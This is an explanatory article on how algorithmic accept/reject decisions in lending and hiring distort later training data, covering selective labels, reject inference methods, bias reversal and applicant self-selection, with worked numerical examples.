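# How accepting and rejecting applicants by algorithm changes the data that later credit and hiring models learn from

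## How does a decision model change the population it later sees?

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, based on what the lender knows about them. Hiring models similarly estimate how well a candidate would perform, based on a résumé or a test. In consumer lending, the estimate often determines whether the applicant gets the loan. Upstart (2026), a US company that supplies models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side. Hiring models tend to leave the final decision to people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes them as scanning résumés, predicting job performance and producing a shortlist for human recruiters to review.

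Developers build these models from records of past cases and assume that future cases will be similar, but using the model undermines that assumption. A lender sees repayment only from the people it lent to, and an employer sees job performance only from the people it hired. People who expect to be rejected may not apply, or may prepare differently. Each model therefore affects the data that the next one learns from. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that an organisation that adopts a prediction tool has in effect changed its policy, and should expect outcomes to change as well.

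### The cycle at a lender and at an employer

A lender's model turns an application form and a credit report into a score, and the lender grants credit to anyone whose score reaches a threshold, called the cut-off score. FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over the next 24 months, so a round of lending can take two years to yield its full record. The lender then fits a new model to the resulting "good" and "bad" accounts.

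*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a manual for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US regulator, lists the data usually used to build that new model: at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The text dates from 2007, but the problem it describes persists. Rejected applicants have no repayment history with the lender, so modellers use reject inference, meaning statistical methods that estimate how these applicants would have turned out. According to the manual, lenders don't lend to them to find out because making loans just to improve a model would cost too much.

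An employer follows the same process as a lender, but with worse data. Candidates answer an advertisement, the model ranks their résumés, and recruiters interview the people near the top and hire a few. Perhaps a year later, the employer attaches a performance rating to each hire's original application and retrains the model. Candidates are selected twice, for the interview and for the offer, and the outcome is usually a manager's opinion, whereas a lender can record whether a payment arrived. Recruiters can also overrule the ranking. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, in which caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Where recruiters do the same, their own habits shape the next training set more than the model's threshold does.

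Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, write the cycle as five steps, which apply to either case:

1. The decision-maker publishes a model, θ.
2. The population responds. Each applicant has features X and an outcome Y, drawn from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model.
3. The decision-maker sees X.
4. It computes a score from X and accepts the applicant if the score is at or above the threshold.
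5. It sees Y only if it accepted the applicant.

The model influences what the applicants are like in step 2 and determines whose outcomes the decision-maker sees in steps 4 and 5. The notation D(θ) comes from performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the distribution they predict. Most work in that theory assumes that the decision-maker sees everyone's outcome, which is false for a lender.

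### Eligible population, applicant pool, accepted sample

Much confusion in this subject arises because "the population" can mean three different groups. The eligible population is everyone who could apply for the loan or job. The applicant pool is the people who do apply in a given round. The accepted sample is the applicants the lender or employer accepted.

The decision-maker has features and outcomes for the accepted sample, only features for the rest of the applicant pool, and normally no data of its own on eligible people who never applied. A bad rate (the share of accepted borrowers who default) therefore describes only the accepted sample. The five-step scheme does not include the eligible population, so people who do not apply show up in it only as a change in D(θ).

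*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) allows for two readings of a rejected applicant's "outcome". Either it exists but is hidden, or it would exist only if the applicant were accepted. The first reading suits a candidate's skill at a job, which the candidate has whether or not anyone hires them. The second seems more accurate for a loan, since nobody repays or defaults on money they never received. The claim that 80% of rejected applicants would repay is then about what would have happened if they had been given loans. Under both readings, rejected applicants' outcomes are missing from the data.

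### Three routes from a decision to later data

A decision can change later data by leaving outcomes unrecorded, changing who applies, or changing the people themselves. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides these effects more finely into five loops, based on which part of the process the decision feeds back into.

Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are recorded only for people whom an earlier decision accepted. In the classification, this is the *model loop*, because the decision determines which cases enter the training data. A lender that could learn how every applicant turned out, accepted or not, would have no model loop, however often it retrained.

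In the *sampling loop*, a model's decisions change who applies later. Pagan and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where a group with a low admission rate one year may send fewer applications the next and could, in the extreme, disappear from the pool. This is self-selection, in which people decide whether to apply based on how likely they think they are to succeed.

Changes in the people themselves cover the remaining three loops:

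- In the *individual loop* the decision alters something real about the person, such as their capacity to repay.
- In the *feature loop* it alters what the lender can observe. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score, and one who defaults gets a lower one. Rejection can feed this loop too: Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, describe the consumer who cannot get a loan for want of a credit history, and cannot build a history for want of a loan.
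- In the *outcome loop* the decision alters the result directly. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the case of a bank that charges a risky-looking applicant a higher interest rate. The higher payments can then cause the default that the model predicted, and the default goes into the records as a correct prediction.

People may also respond to a model deliberately. Pagan and colleagues call a feedback loop adversarial when it arises from an applicant's strategic response. They distinguish an individual loop, such as a student studying and becoming better prepared, from a feature loop, such as a loan applicant opening several credit lines to look better on paper. They acknowledge that the distinction is hard to make, and that many papers claim to model real improvement when they model only a change in observed features.

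All five loops can operate in lending at once, but researchers have studied some more than others. In the published version of the classification, which Baumann's thesis reprints, the table of 27 papers lists 14 under the feature loop and only three under the sampling loop.

Feedback loops do not always make things worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends an item to 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. In the sampling version, users who received no recommendation left, and the group with less initial interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. Part of that decline came from the simulation's design, which drew each replacement from the two groups in proportion to their current size. In the feature version, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest, but the error shrank as new clicks came in. A lender may get a similar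 correction only from the applicants it accepts, since only they produce repayment data.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. Half have long credit files and repay 90% of the time. The other half have short files and would repay 80% of the time. The lender breaks even at a 70% repayment rate, so it should lend to everyone. But it estimated a 60% rate for applicants with short files from a small early sample, so it rejects all of them.

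| | Applicants | Lender's estimate | True repayment rate | Decision | Repayment on record | Applicants after 150 withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long files | 500 | 90% | 90% | accept | 90% | 500 (59%) |
| Short files | 500 | 60% | 80% | reject | none | 350 (41%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 75% | 85% | | 90% | 850 |

A competent lender could make the early mistake by chance. If the sample held ten borrowers with short credit files and the true repayment rate was 80%, there would be about a one in eight chance that six or fewer repaid. If the sample had instead suggested a rate of 95%, the lender would have made the loans, seen a fifth of them fail and corrected the estimate. The low estimate goes uncorrected because the lender stops making the loans that would reveal the error.

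The lender now sees a portfolio with 90% repayment and no short files. Accepting everyone would have given 85%, so rejecting the short-file applicants makes the lender look better by its bad rate (10% against 15%), even though it lowers profit. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, lending breaks even at 70% repayment. The 500 long-file loans earn $100,000, while lending to all 1,000 applicants would have earned $150,000. The lender can't compute that second figure from its portfolio, which has no repayment data for short-file applicants.

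Now suppose 150 of the short-file people stop applying because they have gathered that applications like theirs fail. Short files drop from 500 in 1,000 to 350 in 850, or from 50% to 41% of the applicant pool. The accepted sample is still 500 long-file applicants, 90% of whom repay, so retraining a model on it provides no new evidence about short files. The lender could notice the decline in its application records, but those records would not show whether applicants had been discouraged or, for example, young people had moved out of town.

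To find the error, the lender needs repayment data on people with short credit files, either from its own loans or from another lender's. According to the *Letter to Shareholders* in Upstart's 2025 annual report, Upstart matched records of past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere, and the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won. The letter does not give the underlying accuracy figures, and such data would still omit applicants whom every lender turned down. But a ratio anywhere near that size suggests that the old training data had left Upstart's model weakest on people the company had not served.

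### What kind of shift is this?

Statisticians call a change in the data between training and use a distribution shift, and they classify shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the mix of applicants' features changes, but people with given features repay at the same rate as before. In concept shift, the repayment rate for given features changes. In label shift, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines it, the frequency of each outcome changes, as when more borrowers default, but the mix of features among people with a given outcome stays the same.

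The same route can produce more than one of these types of shift. If the 150 people who withdrew were typical of short-file applicants, the 350 who remain still repay at 80%, and the applicant pool has undergone only covariate shift. If those who withdrew were better risks who could borrow elsewhere and would have repaid at 90%, the rate among the remaining 350 falls to about 76%, which is concept shift even though no individual's ability to repay has changed.

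Applicants can also change their own files, and the effect on later data depends on whether their reliability changes too. Suppose that, in the original pool of 1,000, 100 short-file people open extra accounts until their files look long. If their repayment rate stays at 80%, the rate among long-looking files falls from 90% to about 88%. If they have become as reliable as the people who already had long files, the rate stays at 90% and only the mix of long and short files changes. In Valdrighi and colleagues' formal model, manipulation can change both the features and the chance of a good outcome at given features, whereas genuine improvement changes only the features.

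A recession can produce any of these types of shift, and so can a lender's own model. Researchers call a shift exogenous if it comes from outside and endogenous if the model causes it, meaning that it would not have happened under a different model. The rise in defaults during a recession is exogenous because it happens whichever scorecard a bank uses. An endogenous example is the fall in short-file applicants from 50% to 41%, which would not have happened if the lender had accepted them. Retraining on recent data can adapt a model to a recession without affecting the recession, but when the model caused the shift, a new model may cause another. The FDIC manual attributes the decay of scoring models to economic changes, demographic shifts and entry into new markets, but does not list a scorecard's own effect on who applies.

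Real data mix the two. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution that a decision-maker faces in round t as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where D(θ) is the response to the model, P_t is a distribution that drifts for outside reasons, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the outside part. At α_t = 0 every change comes from the model, and at α_t = 1 none does. The formula is convenient for proofs, but it adds the two sources together as if they were separate streams of people. A recession that also makes applicants quicker to give up after a rejection does not fit it well, because D(θ) itself stays fixed over time.

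A lender's response to an outside shock can also affect whom its later models reject. Chien and colleagues consider a lender that responds to hard times by requiring a higher predicted chance of repayment. In their simulation, raising this threshold once, in the first period, was enough to make every later model reject one group of applicants.

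## What goes wrong when a model learns only from the people it accepted?

A lender can go wrong within a single round, even if the applicant pool stays the same from one year to the next and no one has reacted to its model. The lender fits its new model only to the applicants it accepted, then uses it to score everyone who applies. The harm depends on why the other applicants' outcomes are missing, and on whether the lender is training a model or testing one.

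### Why an outcome is missing

Write X for an applicant's recorded features, Y for the outcome and A for the decision, with A = 1 for an accepted applicant. Statisticians call outcomes missing at random if

P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1 | X)

The equation means that, among applicants with the same recorded features, those who would repay and those who would default had the same chance of acceptance. The name is misleading, because the lender need not have chosen anyone at random. A lender that always follows its scorecard satisfies the equation, since the scorecard uses only X.

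Outcomes are missing not at random when something outside the model's input data affected the decision and is also related to repayment. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who turn down applicants with a county court judgment (a British court order over a debt) even though the scorecard would have passed them. If the model has no record of the judgment, the accepted applicants are safer than rejected ones with identical recorded data.

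The same problem can arise even when staff never override the old model's decisions. Crook and Banasik (2002) explain in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* that the new model has to include every variable that the old one used and that affects default. If a privacy rule removes one of these variables, outcomes that were missing at random can stop being so, even though the lender accepted the same people. Employers are usually worse off than lenders, because an interviewer's impression affects the decision but is seldom fully recorded.

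A small example shows why the features alone can't repair this. Take 200 applicants with identical files, of whom the lender accepted 100, and 90 of those repaid. Perhaps the lender ran out of money and served people in order of application, in which case about 90 of the other 100 would have repaid too. Or perhaps staff turned away the 100 who had court judgments, of whom only 60 would have repaid. The true repayment rate is 90% in one case and 75% in the other, yet the records are the same: 200 files, 100 acceptances, 90 repayments. With Y = 1 for repayment, the rate the lender wants is

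P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) P(A = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0) P(A = 0 | X)

Suppose a lender accepts half of its applicants and 90% of those accepted repay. The lender's records don't show whether the rejected half would have repaid, so the repayment rate across all applicants could be anywhere from 45%, if none of them would have, to 95%, if all of them would have. Records from a million more applicants selected the same way would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not narrow that range.

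Even when outcomes are missing at random, a lender can have no data on some kinds of applicants. The lender that rejected everyone with a short credit file based its decision only on file length, which it had recorded, so the equation held. But it still had no short-file borrowers to learn from. Statisticians use the term overlap for the additional requirement that every kind of applicant have some chance of acceptance. A strict threshold violates overlap because it rejects everyone below it, so the lender has to extrapolate from the people above the threshold to those below.

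### A worse model, and a false idea of how good it is

Selection can make a model less accurate and mislead the lender about how accurate it is. Crook and Banasik could measure the two effects separately because a British lender accepted nearly everyone who applied during a period in 1997. The lender also supplied the decision its usual scorecard would have made for each of the 12,208 applicants. The researchers trained one model on people the lender would normally have accepted and another on a group that also included people it would normally have rejected.

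The comparison used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good applicant above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect). On a test sample of all applicants, the model trained only on accepted people scored 0.782, barely below the 0.784 of the model trained on everyone. But testing the accepted-only model on accepted people alone overstated its performance. Its AUC rose to 0.793, and it classified 76% of cases correctly, compared with 71% among all applicants.

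Training only on accepted applicants probably did little harm here because this lender was lenient. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) reports that it normally accepted two-thirds of applicants and that nearly 30% of those went bad, so the model had plenty of bad borrowers to learn from. An earlier paper, *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003), simulated stricter lenders and found that the safer the group used for training, the less accurate the model was on applicants as a whole. Testing within the safer groups also overstated performance more, sometimes by a very large amount.

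A model can also rank applicants well while getting the level of risk wrong. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, used a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records and found that ignoring rejected applicants had little effect on ranking but significantly harmed the accuracy of the forecasts. This might not matter to a lender that only wants the best 1,000 applicants, but a lender that has to set an interest rate or decide how far down the list to go needs an accurate estimate of the level of risk.

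Testing a new model only on accepted people gives misleading results even when outcomes are missing at random. Suppose a lender accepts the best fifth of its applicants, then tests a new model by ranking those people and measuring the default rate among the top fifth of them. That group is roughly the best 4% of the applicant pool, so its default rate will be far lower than if the new model picked a fifth of all applicants.

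Scoring the rejected applicants with the same model doesn't solve the problem. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian firms, built a scorecard from approved loans and applied it to 264 rejected applicants. It rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk. The researchers concluded that the rejections were "not arbitrary", but they had no repayment outcomes for any of the 264. The lender that wrongly rejected short-file applicants could run the same check, find that its model rated every one of them a bad risk, and conclude that it was right to reject them.

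### How reject inference works

Methods of reject inference differ in what they take for granted about rejected applicants.

Reweighting, also called augmentation, trains only on accepted applicants but gives more weight to those who resemble rejected ones. The analyst first fits a model of who got accepted and sorts everyone into bands by their chance of acceptance. If a band holds 50 accepted and 150 rejected applicants, each accepted one counts four times in training, so that the 50 stand in for all 200. This is valid only if rejected applicants in the band would have repaid at the same rate as accepted ones, which is the missing-at-random condition. It also needs overlap, meaning that every band must contain some accepted applicants to reweight. Banasik and Crook point out the paradox that the method fails if the analyst can reproduce the old accept-or-reject rule perfectly, because then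 no accepted applicant resembles the rejected ones.

Parcelling gives rejected applicants made-up outcomes. A model trained on accepted people scores everyone, and the analyst groups the scores into bands. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) describes how the analyst then multiplies the bad rate in each band by a "prejudice factor" to allow for rejected applicants being riskier than they look. With a bad rate of 10% and a factor of 1.5, the analyst would randomly label 15 of 100 rejected applicants in the band as bad and the other 85 as good. Parcelling can handle outcomes that are missing not at random if the factor is right, but the lender doesn't know the right factor.

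Heckman correction fits one equation for acceptance and another for default, each with an error term for whatever the recorded features leave out. If applicants whom staff accepted despite weak scores default less often than their features predict, the two error terms are correlated. This suggests that staff knew something the records lack, and the default equation can allow for this correlation when predicting for rejected people. The usual version depends on the errors following a normal distribution and on staff having departed from the scoring rule. Banasik and Crook show that if a bank followed its old rule exactly, and the new model merely lacks one of the old variables, the acceptance equation has no error to correlate with the default equation's error, so the correction does nothing.

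Self-learning labels rejected applicants with the model's own predictions, adds the most confident cases to the training data, retrains and repeats. Its weakness is easy to see, since an early mistake becomes training data for the next pass. Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version, bias-aware self-learning:

1. An algorithm that detects unusual cases compares rejected applicants with accepted ones. The analyst drops those who look least like accepted applicants, because labels for them would be guesswork, and those who look most like them, because they add little.
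2. A simple model scores a random portion of the rest and labels only the cases it is most confident about, with more bad labels than good.
3. A more powerful model trains on the accepted applicants plus these additions, and the labelling repeats.
4. The process stops when estimated performance on accepted and rejected applicants together no longer improves.

Most of the gain came from dropping applicants at the start. Labelling every rejected applicant made the training data more representative, but so many of the labels were wrong that the resulting model was worse.

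### A lender that approved some loans at random

Researchers can't tell whether these methods work without knowing how rejected applicants would have turned out, and few have had such data. Kozodoi and colleagues first built a simulation in which they knew every outcome. In it, outcomes were missing at random and a lender retrained its model as loans matured. They measured the bad rate among the applicants a model would accept. The rate was 0.014 when estimated from past accepted clients, but 0.21 when the same model chose from a fresh sample of all applicants. Training on accepted people had a smaller effect, raising the bad rate about 6 percentage points above that of a model trained on everyone's outcomes. Bias-aware self-learning recovered about a quarter of that loss.

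The paper's real data covered small loans in Spain from Monedo, an online lender where three of the five authors worked at the time. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047. It had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have turned down. A loan counted as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. This happened to 39% of the normally accepted loans and 66% of the randomly approved ones.

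Those two figures allow a rough estimate for the rejected group. Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If both samples came from the same pool, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have gone bad. Monedo was therefore right to reject most of them, but roughly a sixth to a quarter would have repaid.

The researchers trained a model with each method and tested it on the random loans. The bad rate in the table is an average over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%, and the last column averages each method's rank across four performance measures.

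| Method | Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad rate among accepted | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware self-learning | labels a selected few, in rounds | 0.817 | 22.1% | 1.72 |
| Parcelling | labels at random within score bands | 0.804 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
| Reweighting | similar accepted people count for more | 0.804 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
| Heckman, two-step | models acceptance and default | 0.803 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
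| **Ignoring rejects** | none | 0.798 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Hard cut-off | labels by predicted score | 0.803 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
| Bureau score | labels by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
| Bivariate probit | Heckman-type model for yes-or-no outcomes | 0.744 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | re-encodes features to reduce the mismatch | 0.730 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
| All rejects bad | labels everyone as a default | 0.668 | 31.4% | 9.56 |

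Only four methods ranked above making no correction, and three of those barely did. Reweighting would prevent about 4 bad loans in 1,000, while bias-aware self-learning, which ranked first, would prevent about 18. The researchers developed that method themselves and tested it at one lender, so other lenders might benefit less. Simulations suggested that it helps mainly when a lender accepts fewer than 20% of applicants, but that threshold depended on assuming that only 30% of applicants were good risks.

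Bivariate probit's poor performance is consistent with Monedo's fully automated approvals, which gave staff few chances to act on information missing from the records. In the simulations, Heckman correction beat self-learning only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions, and it did very badly when they overrode none.

Correcting the evaluation brought a much larger improvement. Kozodoi and colleagues used a method they call Bayesian evaluation, which tests each model on accepted and rejected applicants together. They randomly labeled each rejected applicant good or bad, setting the probability of a bad label to the chance of default implied by an existing score. They then calculated the model's performance and repeated the process with new random labels until the average settled. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in estimating a model's AUC from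 0.123 to 0.011, and in estimating its bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

The method works even though its scores come from a model that learned from accepted people, because a test sample with roughly labelled rejects is closer to the real applicant pool than a sample with none. Its accuracy still depends on those scores. In the main simulation, the method cut the typical error in the bad rate from 20 percentage points to 9, which is still a large error for a lender setting its budget.

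In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that self-learning could add up to 2.07 cents of return per dollar lent, and that better evaluation could add up to 5.76 cents by leading the lender to choose a more profitable acceptance rate. The 2024 preprint also reports gains of $2.97 from self-learning and $29.27 from better evaluation on an average loan of $375. The larger gain is nearly 8 cents per dollar, above the maximum reported in the same preprint, so I trust the ranking of the two gains more than the dollar figures.

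### When the records can't settle the question

Monedo's random loans made it possible to rank the methods. A lender without such loans has to rely on its records, and Bücker (2026) argues in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that one German bank's records were not enough. The bank had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Bücker had co-written a 2013 study that used these data to correct for outcomes missing not at random.

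That correction needs a shadow variable, which is a recorded characteristic that helps to predict repayment but did not itself influence acceptance. Suppose people who have lived longer at one address repay more often, but the bank ignored this when choosing whom to accept. If rejected applicants had moved more recently than accepted ones with otherwise similar files, the bank must have been screening on something else related to repayment. The size of the difference helps to estimate how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

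The 2013 study used months at the current address because it had almost no bearing on acceptance. Bücker reproduced the original results, then checked the other requirement, that the variable predict repayment, and found that it barely did. It scored 0.33 on a test where analysts usually want at least 10 and a completely useless variable typically scores about 0.45. None of the other 12 characteristics would have worked either. Only the credit bureau score predicted repayment strongly enough, but it had also strongly influenced acceptance.

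The original estimate implied that a good applicant's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad applicant with the same recorded features. Bücker's recalculated 95% range runs from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and Bücker cautions that even this range has not been proven to contain the true value 95% of the time. The data are therefore consistent both with a bank that had hardly any information beyond the recorded features and with one that could pick out good borrowers almost perfectly.

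Bücker also proves that this result should be expected when a lender's score makes the best use of the recorded characteristics to predict default. Any recorded characteristic that helps the prediction then affects the score, and therefore acceptance, so one that the lender ignored can't help. The proof doesn't rule out a usable variable that the lender never saw, or one whose effect the scorecard can't represent, such as a risk that is high at both ends of a scale and low in the middle. Bücker also found no usable variable in a much larger set of 1.8 million applications made to LendingClub, a US online lender, in 2014.

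An analyst can instead assume a limit on how much unrecorded factors affected who was accepted, then check which conclusions still hold. For the German bank's existing customers, Bücker assumed that a good applicant was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same record. The ordinary model had nine statistically significant coefficients. Under this assumption, only the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class was still clearly positive or negative at 95% confidence.

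*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the choice between models. It uses 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes, and measures tail risk, the average error among the worst 5% of a model's predictions. On issued loans alone, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk of three models, at 0.661. When rejected applicants were included, with outcomes assumed to be missing at random, it had the highest, at 0.813, compared with 0.805 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for gradient boosting. This second ranking is uncertain because 180,903 of the applications had credit scores below 660, a range in which LendingClub had issued no loans.

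Mansouri then took loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of those outcomes, in a way that depended on the outcome. Assuming that the hidden outcomes were missing at random produced a definite winner in all 120 comparisons between models, but 16 of those results were wrong. Allowing for how strongly the hiding actually depended on the outcome settled only 37 of the 60 comparisons at the 5% tail, but all 37 were right. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when Mansouri chose the cases that mattered most to the tail, compared with 16% when the cases were chosen at random.

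### When a biased employer makes a model favour the group it rejected

Hidden information can also lead a model trained on biased decisions to reverse the bias, rather than repeat it as is commonly believed. Rambachan and Roth (2020) show this in *Bias In, Bias Out?* using a theoretical model of hiring. A manager sees both an applicant's recorded features and something unrecorded, such as the impression made at an interview. The manager predicts performance correctly but requires higher predicted performance from one group. An algorithm then learns from the people hired to predict performance using their recorded features and group membership.

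Suppose applicants from groups A and B have identical résumés. The interview divides each group into equal thirds, whose members have a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of doing well in the job. The manager hires anyone from group A with at least a 60% chance, but requires at least 80% from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of all applicants | 70% | 70% |
| Share hired | 67% | 33% |
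| Prediction from a model trained on hires' performance | 80% | 90% |
| Prediction from a model trained on who got hired | 67% | 33% |
| Prediction if everyone not hired counts as a failure | 53% | 30% |

The model trained on performance overestimates both groups because both sets of hires did well at interview. It overestimates group B by more because group B's hires had to meet a higher standard. An employer that used the model to choose between two identical résumés would pick the applicant from group B. Rambachan and Roth prove more generally that the higher the standard for a group, the higher the algorithm's prediction for members of that group with any given features. They call this bias reversal.

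The last two rows of the table show how a different training target brings the bias back. Many hiring algorithms learn to predict the recruiter's decision, so they inherit any bias the recruiter had. A model that treats missing outcomes as failures also inherits that bias. In lending, this means labelling every rejected applicant as bad, the method that came last on Monedo's data. The conference abstract *Reject Inference* similarly warns that reject inference in general may amplify unfairness if the lender rejected a protected group too often, but it gives no results.

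Reversal also requires that the decision-maker used unrecorded information. An automated lender that decides only on the recorded features X, as Monedo largely did, doesn't select borrowers for unrecorded strengths, so a higher bar for one group doesn't raise that group's predicted repayment at given features. If the bar is so high that nobody in the group with those features is accepted, there are no repayment records to base a prediction on, and retraining may never correct the gap.

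The result also depends on how the manager discriminates. Rambachan and Roth's manager judges both groups equally well but holds one to a higher standard. Suppose instead that the manager ignores group B's interviews and hires a third of the group at random. Group B's hires then succeed 70% of the time, so the model predicts 70% for group B and 80% for group A, and the manager's bias carries over to the model. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or less accurate judgements about one group, could change their result.

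The outcome has to be fair too. If the same manager writes the performance reviews and marks group B down, the training data will contain that prejudice directly.

Finally, the algorithm has to be able to tell the groups apart, which the law may forbid. In the example, a model that couldn't use group membership would predict 83% for everyone with that résumé, and group B would gain no advantage. Where other features partly reveal the group, the effect can go in either direction. The proof also assumes unlimited data, but an employer that hires few people from group B may get a very noisy estimate for them.

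Rambachan and Roth tested their result on New York police records of more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013, treating the officer's stated reason for a stop as the hidden information. Here, bias means that officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, so more of those searched carry nothing. The researchers selectively removed searches from the data to simulate different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on what searches found placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model trained on whom officers searched placed more there. Because the researchers created the selection themselves, following their own theory, the test shows that the effect can appear in realistic data, but not how often real managers or loan officers discriminate in the way that produces it.

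## Do algorithmic decisions change who applies?

The lender in the previous section drew the same kind of applicants every year. In practice, people choose whether to apply, and a model can affect that choice. They may learn how the model treats people like them, though the evidence for this effect comes mainly from theory and surveys of borrowers. They may also dislike having a machine judge them at all, which researchers have tested in experiments.

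### When is it worth applying?

Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, model an employer that selects in two stages. A classifier f screens the applicants. Those who pass take an accurate but costly test, such as a trial period, and the employer hires everyone who proves to be qualified. Getting the job is worth 1 to the candidate, and taking the test costs c, a number between 0 and 1. With ŷ = 1 if the classifier passes the candidate and y = 1 if the candidate is qualified, applying brings a gain of

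ŷ (y − c)

Candidates know neither value in advance. But the employer publishes the classifier's precision for each group z, meaning the share of the people it passes who are qualified. A candidate in that group can then work out the expected gain:

P(ŷ = 1 | z) × (precision_z − c)

As long as the classifier passes someone in the group, this is zero or more whenever precision is at least c. The whole group therefore applies if precision reaches the cost of the test, and stays away if it doesn't. The applicant pool has the distribution

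p_f(x, y) = p(x, y) / A for people who apply, and 0 for everyone else

where p describes the eligible population and A is the share of it that applies. A different classifier would have a different precision for each group, and so would attract a different pool. This is one concrete version of the D(θ) in the first section.

Take two groups of 100 candidates and a test that costs 0.6.

| | Pass the screen | Qualified among them | Precision | Expected gain | Apply? |
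|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 30 | 75% | +0.06 | yes |
| Group 2 | 40 | 22 | 55% | −0.02 | no |
| Group 2, higher threshold | 20 | 14 | 70% | +0.02 | yes |

With the original threshold, only group 1 applies. If 50 of the 100 people in group 1 and 35 of the 100 in group 2 are qualified, then half of the applicants are qualified, compared with 42.5% of the eligible population. Raising the threshold for group 2 leads its members to apply, because anyone who passes the stricter screen has a better chance of passing the test.

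That last result assumes that applicants lose nothing if the screen rejects them. Suppose instead that the effort of writing an application lowers each applicant's payoff by 0.03. Group 1 still applies, but group 2 no longer applies under either threshold, because its small chance of passing doesn't justify the effort. For loans and jobs that take effort to apply for, both the rejection rate and precision should affect who applies.

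Higher precision can also leave applicants worse off. In an example from the paper, 15 people apply, 10 of them are qualified, and the test costs 0.5. One classifier passes 10 people, 7 of them qualified, so its precision is 70%. Another passes all 15, so its precision is 67%. The average applicant gains 0.133 under the first and 0.167 under the second, because the more precise classifier turns away three qualified people.

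An employer that understands how people decide whether to apply can use this to control who applies. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if a classifier can adjust its scores separately for each group, the version that is most accurate on those who apply attracts at most one of the groups whose share of qualified members is below c. They also simulated application decisions using US census records, with c = 0.7. Compared with ordinary training, training that anticipated self-selection raised accuracy among applicants from 85.2% to 91.1%, but reduced the average number of racial groups applying from 3.0 out of four to 1.1. A regulator who checked such a classifier for fairness using only data on applicants might find nothing wrong, because the groups it served badly would be missing.

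The model assumes that people know the classifier's precision for their group and respond rationally. Few employers publish this figure, so real candidates have to rely on impressions, including their impressions of AI.

### Telling candidates that AI will judge them

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant did timed arithmetic, then wrote a short application describing their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. They then decided whether to apply under each of four scoring arrangements, presented in random order: a human alone, GPT-4o alone, a human who had seen GPT-4o's scores, and GPT-4o given the human's scores. Applying paid £16 if the application ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise. Not applying paid £4, so applying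 had the higher expected payoff for anyone with more than a one in four chance of winning.

When only a human did the scoring, 33.4% of women and 33.1% of men applied. When only GPT did, the rates fell to 28.8% and 30.0%. Fewer people were deterred when a human made the final decision after seeing GPT's scores, and neither sex's rate was then significantly below the human-only rate. Letting GPT decide after seeing the human's scores still deterred women, of whom 29.8% applied.

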